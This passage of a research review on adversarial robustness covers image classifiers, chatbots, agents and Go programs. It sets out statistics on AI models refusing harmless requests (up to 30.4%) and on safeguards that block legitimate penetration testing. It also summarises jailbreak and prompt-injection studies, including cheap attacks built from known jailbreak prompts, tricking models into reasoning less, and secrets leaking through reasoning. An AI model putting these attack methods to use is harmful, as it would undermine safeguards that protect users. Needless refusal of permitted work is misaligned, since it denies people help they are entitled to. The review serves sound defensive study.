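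Even without an opponent, capability wasn't enough on a harder version with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages. With long reasoning, Sol chose the best product in 90.0% of attempts on the neutral site and in none of 50 attempts on the manipulative one. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product. Its score rose from 0% to 80.0% when Li and colleagues gave it a procedure for fixing the user's aims before browsing and checking the choice before buying.

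The same procedure helped a weaker model much less. On the standard tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 11.7% to 66.7%, but Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, reached only 4.2% with it. Further training on examples of the procedure raised Qwen's score to 22.9%. Targeted work and capability therefore seem to depend on each other. Sol could find the best product but didn't until someone told it how, and Qwen often couldn't carry out the instructions.

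### Why effort achieved less on images

Image classifiers are still not robust, although researchers have worked on the problem for more than a decade. The robustness record on CIFAR-10 has risen by less than ten points since the end of 2020. This is a serious problem for any version of the effort explanation in which robustness improves as easily as capability once people work on it.

The evidence readily supports a weaker claim, that targeted work is necessary for robustness but can bring small returns. Yang and colleagues' ordinary classifier had a robust accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10, and the current record is 75.28%. Practically all of that gain came from methods designed for robustness, while years of progress in ordinary accuracy contributed almost nothing by themselves.

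Some of the work also went into defences that failed on re-testing, so counting papers overestimates the useful effort on the problem. That explanation is less convincing since 2020, because RobustBench's standard attack made weak defences easier to spot.

Progress looks slow on images and fast on chatbots partly because the two are scored differently. A classifier's robust accuracy doesn't rise when attacks become harder but still succeed. By that standard, the chatbots in UK AISI's comparison made no progress either, because the testers broke both. The improvement shows up only in the time the testers needed. Someone who timed attacks on image classifiers might find faster progress there too, although a longer attack takes little extra effort if it is fully automatic.

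Chatbot developers also have defences that the leaderboard doesn't allow. A company that runs its own model can monitor it, suspend suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses after someone reports them. On RobustBench, the attacker has a copy of the classifier and can study it indefinitely, and the classifier must label every image. The nearest equivalent among language models is one with downloadable weights. UK AISI has seen much less progress in defending these models, even in exploratory research, because users can easily remove the training to refuse and switch off any monitor. Targeted work seems to improve robustness faster when the defender controls the system and can respond to attacks than when the attacker has a full copy of it.

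### What defences cost

Developers might also leave a system vulnerable because the available defences make it worse for legitimate users. The simplest way to make a chatbot refuse more harmful requests is to make it refuse more requests of every kind. OpenAI's tests on biology questions measure both sides of this trade-off for the models without their monitors.

| Model | Unsafe answers, severe-risk requests | Unsafe answers, dual-use requests | Harmless requests refused |
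|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |

Dual-use requests concern work with both legitimate and harmful applications. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, unsafe answers to the most serious requests fell by more than half, but the share of harmless requests that the model refused doubled to 30.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1% of harmless requests but gave unsafe answers somewhat more often than GPT-5.4.

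The trade-off isn't fixed, however, because targeted work can reduce both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. Compared with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer unsafe answers to severe-risk requests and refused far fewer harmless ones, although it did slightly worse on dual-use requests. OpenAI had added training examples near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests, where earlier models made mistakes in both directions.

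Cybersecurity is harder in this respect because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. When Claude Fable 5 receives a cybersecurity request, Anthropic's classifiers pass it to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, scores far higher on skills such as exploit development. This means legitimate users of Fable 5 lose most of the improvement in this field. SecurityBrief UK reports that the blocked activities include penetration testing, in which companies hire specialists to attack their systems to find weaknesses.

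OpenAI says that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they inconvenience harmless users. It lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model and gives verified security professionals wider access. Both measures reduce the inconvenience, but verification takes work, and an attacker who gets hold of a trusted account could exploit its wider access.

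Defences use computing power too. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or 80 such chips running for a year. Four outside organisations also did more than a month of testing. Once the model is in use, a fast classifier screens every conversation and sends only suspicious material to a slower model that reasons about it, which should reduce the computing power needed per request. For image classifiers, most of the extra computation happens earlier, during adversarial training.

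These drawbacks help explain why progress has been so uneven. Few users need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a developer can defend that area heavily and annoy relatively few people. But many programmers need help with security, and a strict filter there blocks valuable work. In OpenAI's tests, the monitors caught 94.8% of risky biology examples but only 80.6% of risky cybersecurity ones, and UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity.

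## What more compute buys for image classifiers

Image classifiers are the cleanest test of the structural explanation, because researchers can add compute while keeping the task, the images and the allowed changes to those images fixed. If worst-case performance is harder to improve than average performance, ordinary training on more data should do little for robust accuracy, and adversarial training should raise it slowly.

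### Ordinary training at scale

CLIP, the captioned-image model that did well on ImageNet-A, allows a direct test of the first prediction. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked a version of CLIP that labels 76.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps, the usual limit for ImageNet. CLIP's robust accuracy was 0% on ImageNet and on five related collections, including ImageNet-A.

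Other classifiers do little better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without adversarial training below 10%. Ordinary scaling does help when images are altered without being optimised against the model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that failure rates on such images, including blurred and noisy ones, fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

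### The cost of adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues worked out how much compute the attacks add to training by counting forward passes, where one forward pass means running the network once on one image. An ordinary training step consists of one forward pass and one backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the whole step is equivalent to about three forward passes.

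Their adversarial step starts with ten rounds of attack. Each round takes two passes, one to run the network and one to work out how to change the image. The attack also needs one pass on the unaltered image, for a total of 21. The parameter update then takes six more, because it uses both the original image and the attacked copy. The whole step takes 27 passes, nine times as many as an ordinary step.

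*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times for this multiple and shows that developers can avoid much of the extra computation. In its ImageNet tests, doing most of the training on images with a quarter of the pixels cut computation by about 75% and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using three rounds of attack in that phase instead of one would have doubled the computation without improving the result.

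### A scaling law for robust accuracy

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues trained mainly on synthetic ones from image generators. Over 238 training runs, they varied the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of those images. The networks they used to fit their scaling law had between 6 million and 316 million parameters, and most of the training sets had between 5 million and 100 million images. They measured image quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), a statistical distance between synthetic and real images that is 0 for a perfect match. Their seven generator settings had FIDs ranging from 1.65 (the best) to 35.54 (the worst).

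They then fitted a formula for the loss $L$, a measure of error on test images that combines performance with and without an attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term is the loss that comes from using too small a model, and the second is the loss from using too few images. Both shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow. $E'$ is a floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The quality of the images affects the second and third terms:

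$$B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The fitted values are $A = 6.69$, $\alpha = 0.24$, $B = 9.89$, $\beta = 0.23$ and $E = 0.48$. The floor would be 0.48 with perfect synthetic images and is 0.56 with the best generator. Worse images raise the floor. They also lower $B'$, because adding more of them helps less.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 runs with the best generator, and the two FID exponents to runs with three other generators. The formula then accurately predicted the loss for two generator settings they had left out of the fit.

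The paper also showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training set. With the same amount of computation, a 79-million-parameter model trained on more images reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the earlier model, which had 267 million parameters. A network with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats, then reached 73.71%. Training it took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

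### What each tenfold increase buys

Training one of these networks takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ operations, compared with the usual estimate of $6ND$ for a language model. The attack accounts for a factor of nine, and most of the remaining difference is because these networks apply each parameter at many positions in the image.

For a fixed number of operations $C$, the lowest loss comes from increasing $N$ and $D$ at almost the same rate, roughly as $\sqrt{C}$. Substituting these best values into the formula gives

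$$L - E' \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} = C^{-0.117}$$

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore removes about 24% of the loss above the floor. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that robust accuracy falls almost linearly as the loss $L$ rises, following $1.2575 - 0.7496L$. Combining these two relationships gives the following scores.

| Training operations | Robust accuracy, best generator (FID 1.65) | Robust accuracy, perfect synthetic images (FID 0) |
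|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| $10^{22}$ | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| $10^{23}$ | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| $10^{24}$ | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| $10^{25}$ | 80.2% | 85.7% |
| $10^{26}$ | 81.0% | 86.7% |
| $10^{30}$ | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

(These scores are for a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack, which would give results about a point lower.)

With the best generator, the first tenfold increase in compute raises robust accuracy by about two and a half points, and the fifth adds less than one. Training Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023, took about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations by the counting method that Bartoldson and colleagues use for language models. Using that much compute on a classifier that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes would bring its robust accuracy to about 77%.

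The predicted plateau near 90% assumes perfect synthetic images. With the best generator Bartoldson and colleagues had, the plateau is about 84%. They estimate that even with perfect images, reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

These predictions extrapolate a long way from runs of about $10^{21}$ operations, and the plateau depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve with no floor on the loss. At $10^{25}$ operations, with images of nearly the best quality, it predicts a loss of 0.50, while the two versions with a floor predict 0.61 and 0.63. These losses correspond to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The slow rise in accuracy near current levels of compute is much better established than where it would stop.

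Ordinary loss falls faster with computation, at least in language models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fitted the same kind of formula to ordinary language modelling and found exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, compared with 0.24 and 0.23 for robust loss. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much computation with the language-model exponents and about 370 times as much with the robust ones. This is only a rough comparison, because the two losses measure different things. But the ninefold increase in computation per training step can't explain the difference, because a constant multiple shifts the curve without changing its slope.

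Model size and data also grow at about the same rate in Hoffmann and colleagues' results. We expected this pattern for robust models based on Bubeck and Sellke's law, but ordinary training shows it too, so the pattern is weak evidence for their theory.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found even smaller returns. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, took the best score at each level of computation, and fitted

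$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto C^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies robust accuracy by 1.023, which turns 60% into 61.4%. The exponent is rounded to two decimal places, so the gain could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points.

Debenedetti and colleagues' largest runs used between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ operations, a range in which Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of about four points. The results probably disagree mainly because of data. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million synthetic images, so extra computation went into larger models, more attack rounds and more passes over the same images. They also noticed that robustness scaled much better with synthetic data than without it.

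They also had trouble reproducing earlier work. One published recipe had reached 63.58%, but their version reached only 59.92%. By their formula, that shortfall would cancel the gain from more than a hundredfold increase in computation. They state that ordinary training benefits much more from scaling, but they did not fit a curve for it to compare with their own.

### How people do on the same images

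A plateau near 90% could be caused by a fault in the test rather than a limit of the models. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4 to label the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. The people were right about 64% of the time. Assuming that the people and GPT-4 would also have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, as the model did, the people would average 90.46% over the whole test and GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

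Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. One horse now looked like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model.

Changes of at most 8 colour steps were enough to change the correct label of these images. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 54 steps apart, because an altered horse can look like a dog to people without being close to any real photograph of a dog. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also argues that changes of 8 steps can alter the class people see, though it was written to defend a method that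 others had reported breaking.

Invalid images make up 28% of the best model's failures, so the measurement explanation is right that nobody should expect a score near 100%. Since the end of 2020, the CIFAR-10 record has closed 38% of the gap to a ceiling of 90.46%, compared with 28% of the gap to 100%.

But invalid images don't explain the gap between the model's 74% and the average person's 90%. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed those images, their model's score rose to 79.49% and the average person's to 96.46%, so the gap barely changed, from 16.8 points to 17.0. The model still failed on 1,902 images that met their test for validity.

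The 90% human score is uncertain. All three people belonged to the research group, and they got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images wrong, so the attack didn't cause all their mistakes. If only the 727 invalid images were impossible to classify correctly, the maximum accuracy would be about 93%. The attack searched for changes that fooled the model, and nobody ran a similar search against the people, so their score doesn't measure human robust accuracy.

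### Results since the scaling law

Two groups have narrowly beaten 73.71% on CIFAR-10. Amini and colleagues set the record, 75.28%, by applying a method called MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' finished network. MeanSparse replaces any value inside the network that is close to its usual average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. It requires no retraining, but it does need a pass over the training images, which took less than two minutes on two similar models.

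According to the scaling law, a gain of 1.6 points should take about four times as much computation. Some of the gain from MeanSparse may not be real, because the method masks the gradient, as many failed defences did. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and report that an adaptive attack slightly reduces the gain, but they found that most of it survived, including under attacks that use only the model's outputs.

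The other improvement came from switching to a vision transformer, a kind of network that has largely replaced older designs on bigger image collections. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% with one in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, which reports results for a smaller and a larger version.

| Model | Training length (epochs) | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
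|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger transformer | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Smaller transformer | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last row uses roughly 17 times as much compute as the first, and its robust accuracy is 3.7 points higher. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of about 3.8 points for the same increase in compute. The better design seems to have raised the curve of robust accuracy against compute by about a point without making it steeper.

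The table also shows that, in the same models, the extra computation removed 25% of the errors on ordinary images but only 13% of the errors under attack. Excluding the errors that people would also make, based on human accuracy of 90.46%, raises the 13% to about 19%. So invalid images account for perhaps half of the difference between the two reductions.

Data made a larger difference than computation. In a test with the smaller transformer, Wu and colleagues kept the training length fixed and changed only the mix of images. Robust accuracy under a weaker attack rose from 56.9% with CIFAR-10's own images to 73.8% when 90% of the images were synthetic. Ordinary accuracy rose by about as much, from 77.2% to 94.4%, so the benefit wasn't specific to robustness.

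Synthetic data also narrowed the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, as Schmidt and colleagues' theory would suggest. The gap was 49 points for Yang and colleagues' network. For a later model trained with 50 million synthetic images, Amini and colleagues measured 94.7% on training images and 73.5% on test images under a single attack, which is still a large gap of 21 points.

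New defences score much lower on smaller models. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares recent defences on a mid-sized network that researchers have used for years. Two of these defences, from 2025 and 2026, still scored only about 50% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks. Larger models and far more data probably account for most of the gap between 50% and the record of 75%.

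Scaling up adversarial training has brought bigger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters, five times the previous maximum, on about a billion images from the web. Robust accuracy rose by 11.4 points to 71.0%. This gain is larger than the CIFAR-10 formula predicts from any amount of additional compute with the best generator. Earlier ImageNet models had used far less data, so they were probably on a steeper part of the curve.

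*Double Visual Defense* reports a similar result for a version of CLIP trained adversarially from the start. It reached 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier version, which had only brief adversarial training at the end. The new model's ordinary accuracy was 74.8%, within two points of the CLIP model that scored 0% under attack.

In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) increased both model size and the amount of synthetic data and reached 71.54% on ImageNet, only half a point above the 2024 result. ImageNet's limit of 4 colour steps is half of CIFAR-10's, so scores on the two aren't comparable. Bartoldson and colleagues expect attacks to produce invalid images on ImageNet too, but they didn't count them, so it is unclear how far 71.54% is from the ceiling.

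## What more compute buys for language models and game-playing systems

In the image experiments, defenders used more computing power while the attack stayed much the same. Real attackers can use more too. If the structural explanation is right, defenders should stay at a disadvantage as both sides increase their computing power.

### Model size and adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, varied model size, adversarial training and attack strength separately. They tested two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. In six tasks, models chose one of two labels, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. In a seventh, they had to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate is measured only on items the model got right before the attack, so ordinary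 mistakes don't count against the model's robustness. Such mistakes were rare on the spam task, where the smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate and the largest 99%.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were clearly more robust on only two of the four classification tasks tested.

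On the refusal task, robustness rose steadily with model size. But unlike the classifiers, these models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it. If so, larger models benefit more from targeted work on robustness but still need it.

They then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Ordinary accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, whereas Yang and colleagues' image classifier lost ten percentage points of accuracy.

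Progress was probably faster partly because the attacker had fewer options. The main attack could add only ten tokens (word fragments) to the end of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that allows about $10^{47}$ additions, compared with more than $10^{3{,}700}$ changes to a CIFAR-10 image. The low success rates apply only to attacks of a given strength. When the attacker ran for longer, its success rate rose smoothly, even against the adversarially trained models.

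Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to become as robust as small models. But each round took more compute, and the larger models used more in total. Large and small models improved at about the same rate, so large models that started with an advantage kept it but didn't extend it.

Robustness carried over to some attacks the models had not trained on. Training against the main attack, which uses the model's gradients, also protected models of every size against a weaker attack. Training against random text was less useful. It lowered the main attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less.

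Robustness also depended on where the attacker added the text. When it was placed 90% of the way through instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones generally kept less. No model was reliably robust when the text came at the beginning. Spammers can put text anywhere in an email, so a filter trained only on additions at the end would still be vulnerable.

### When both sides spend more

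Gleave, one of the researchers on this study, had reported in 2024 that defenders needed orders of magnitude more compute than attackers. The finished paper also shows how the balance changes as spending rises. Let $D$ be the compute spent on adversarial training and $A$ the compute an attacker needs per item to succeed 2% of the time. On a plot with logarithmic scales, a straight line of slope $s$ means

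$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

where $k$ is a constant for that model. If $s = 1$, the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model size they studied, so an attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling.

With an illustrative slope of 0.5, an attacker needs only $2^{0.5} = 1.41$ times as much compute to keep a 2% success rate when the defender doubles its compute. If the defender uses 100 times as much, the attacker needs 10 times as much. If both sides double their compute, the attacker has 1.41 times what it needs for a 2% success rate, so it succeeds more often.

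How much more often depends on a second relationship. Howe and colleagues describe the success rate $\rho$ of an attack with compute $\kappa$ by a straight line in log-odds:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

While the success rate $\rho$ is small, it is roughly proportional to $\kappa^{a}$. If $a$ were 1, the attacker's surplus would raise it from 2% to about 2.8%.

The attacker's advantage may still shrink, because a defender can also move to a larger model. Each model size has its own line on the plot, and the lines for larger models are higher. Suppose some amount of adversarial training forces an attacker to use 1 unit of compute per item. With a slope of 0.5, four times as much training on the same model raises that to 2 units. If using the same compute to train a larger model raised it to 6 units, the attacker's compute would have grown sixfold while the defender's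 grew fourfold, even though each line has a slope below 1. Howe and colleagues conclude that if the lines keep moving this way, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

That is an extrapolation, and the plot leaves out some of the compute. The defender's total includes adversarial training but not the original training of the larger model, although a developer might train that model anyway to gain capability. The attacker's total is for a single item, while the defender trains once for all of them. Attack compute also rises partly because each step runs a bigger model. The slopes were even lower when the attacker used a method or a position that the model had not trained on.

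### Cheap attacks

An attacker can also choose a method that needs less compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute it took to jailbreak half the items in a set of harmful requests. It compared an attack that uses gradients with one that needs less compute because it draws on known jailbreak prompts. The models had ordinary safety training, and the figures below are in trillions of operations.

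| Qwen2.5 model | Cost of 50% success, expensive attack | Cost of 50% success, cheap attack | Success within ten steps, expensive attack | Success within ten steps, cheap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

The expensive attack cost 20 times as much against the largest model as against the smallest, and the cheap attack cost 2.8 times as much. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so most of the 20-fold increase probably reflects the cost of running it. The 2.8-fold figure may understate the change, because the totals for both models include an automatic judge that costs about the same to run for every model. The larger model was safer mainly against the expensive attack, which a sensible attacker wouldn't choose, since the cheap one still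 worked on 94% of requests to the largest model within ten steps.

More training can make a model less robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after successive stages of training. The low-effort attack succeeded 100% of the time against the base model and 50% of the time after training on example answers. The rate rose to 67% after training on people's preferences and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers suggest that the last two stages covered few attacks and did less to encourage refusals. That fits the effort explanation, since compute used for other goals undid some of the earlier gain.

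Safety training can be similarly narrow. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning against attacks written in natural language. This training cut the success rate from 98% to 75% for an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request. But the rate rose from 36% to 67% for the gradient attack, which produces text unlike ordinary language.

### Compute spent on reasoning

A developer can also add compute while the model is in use, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They did no adversarial training for the tasks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a block of attacker-controlled text. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained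 planted instructions.

For any fixed level of attack on clear-cut tasks like these, attack success rates mostly fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. Stronger attacks took more reasoning to resist. Zaremba and colleagues varied both the attacker's and the defender's resources but did not report a slope like Howe and colleagues', so their results don't settle which side gains more when both double them. The results show that a general improvement can make a model more robust to an opponent, whereas in the shopping tests described earlier, longer reasoning had helped only against fixed sales tactics.

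The gain was smaller against human attackers. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

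The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. They collected only 20 successful prompts per level, so the small differences among the middle levels mean little.

Longer reasoning gave little protection against misuse when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker usually found a version of a harmful request that the model could answer without clearly breaking its policy. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between that policy and the automatic grader, which supports the measurement explanation in this case.

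At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker could also induce o1-mini to reason less, which made it more vulnerable, so the defender doesn't fully control how much compute goes into the defence. This attack worked less well on o1-preview.

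Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, letting them reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. Over that range, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%, and from keeping a secret in its instructions about 60% of the time to about 80%. As in OpenAI's results, extra reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however long it reasoned.

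The result reversed when Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the final answer. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. They explain this with the same arithmetic that makes worst-case scores low. For example, if each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing something the attacker wants, the chance that at least one token does is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attack. A secret has leaked as soon as it appears in reasoning that the attacker can read, but an injected instruction may do no harm if the model considers and rejects it. Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the risk, because some agents act through tools while they are still reasoning.

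More reasoning also helped little against altered images in OpenAI's tests. At the highest level of reasoning shown, the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%, even though the images had been made to fool a different company's model. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning can't help much if the attack has already corrupted the model's perception of the image. They compared three related models with little or no, moderate and extensive adversarial training, and told each to ignore text in a picture. They then ran a gradient attack and measured how far each model remained from producing the attacker's chosen answer (higher is safer).

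| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model that was already most robust. In a separate test, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from extra reasoning until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained its image-processing component. In these tests, extra reasoning added to the benefits of adversarial training but couldn't replace it.

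Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether reasoning makes models safer. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) cites one comparison in which attacks succeeded 34.94% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 39.14% against its non-reasoning counterpart, and another in which reasoning models became safer with reasoning switched off. The paper suggests that studies using general attacks tend to find a benefit, while those using attacks designed for reasoning models tend to find harm. Fortune (2025) describes a study of the second kind, in which attack success rates rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% at natural reasoning lengths and at least 80% with extended reasoning. An adaptive attacker would choose the kind of attack that benefits from the model's reasoning.

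The form of reasoning also seems to affect robustness. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models that reason in hidden lists of numbers, which takes less compute than reasoning in words, were generally less robust than models that reason in text. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) finds that reasoning can make a model less likely to refuse, and that training the model to decide about safety before it starts reasoning makes attacks succeed less often without hurting its reasoning ability.

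Results for commercial models are mixed, even within one company. In February 2026, Anthropic published prompt-injection tests of the same models with and without extended reasoning. The figures are attack success rates per attempt, without extra safeguards.

| Model | Coding, extended | Coding, standard | Computer use, extended | Computer use, standard | Browser, extended | Browser, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
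| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% | 31.6% | 41.8% | 19.0% | 20.45% | 16.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 28.0% | 35.4% | 6.40% | 5.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 0.29% | 0.49% |

Extended reasoning never hurt in the coding tests, but it more than doubled Sonnet 4.5's failure rate when the model operated a computer. For Opus 4.6, extended reasoning helped a little or made no difference. In the coding and browser tests, the choice of model mattered much more than the amount of reasoning. With standard reasoning, for example, the browser attack's success rate fell from 5.06% against Opus 4.5 to 0.49% against Opus 4.6.

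### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Robustness should be relatively easy to achieve in the board game Go. The best programs play far better than any person, an opponent can make only legal moves, and the programs already learn by playing against an opponent. The measurement explanation also barely applies, because every game has a clear winner.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, when KataGo was searching enough to play at a superhuman level. Training this opponent took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The opponent played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. It had trained by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo, and had found positions that KataGo misjudged, typically involving a ring-shaped group of stones. Human experts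 could use the same strategy to beat KataGo.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already put the first in place by adding hand-built examples of the losing positions to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. They then trained new opponents against each defended program.

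| Defence | Positions searched per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, new opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, new opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

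All three defences failed, although KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level. The 91% win rate came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Nearly all the other wins came from variations on the original ring. People handle these variations as easily as the original, but each one was new to KataGo.

Defending against a known opponent took relatively little compute. With enough search, each defender in the nine-round series soon won more than 95% of its games against the opponent it had trained against, and the attackers' training used 18 times as much compute as the defenders'. But the new opponent that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the compute behind the defended program, most of which had gone into learning Go rather than into the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough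 collection of attacks might eventually work, if someone finds a way to generate them with less compute.

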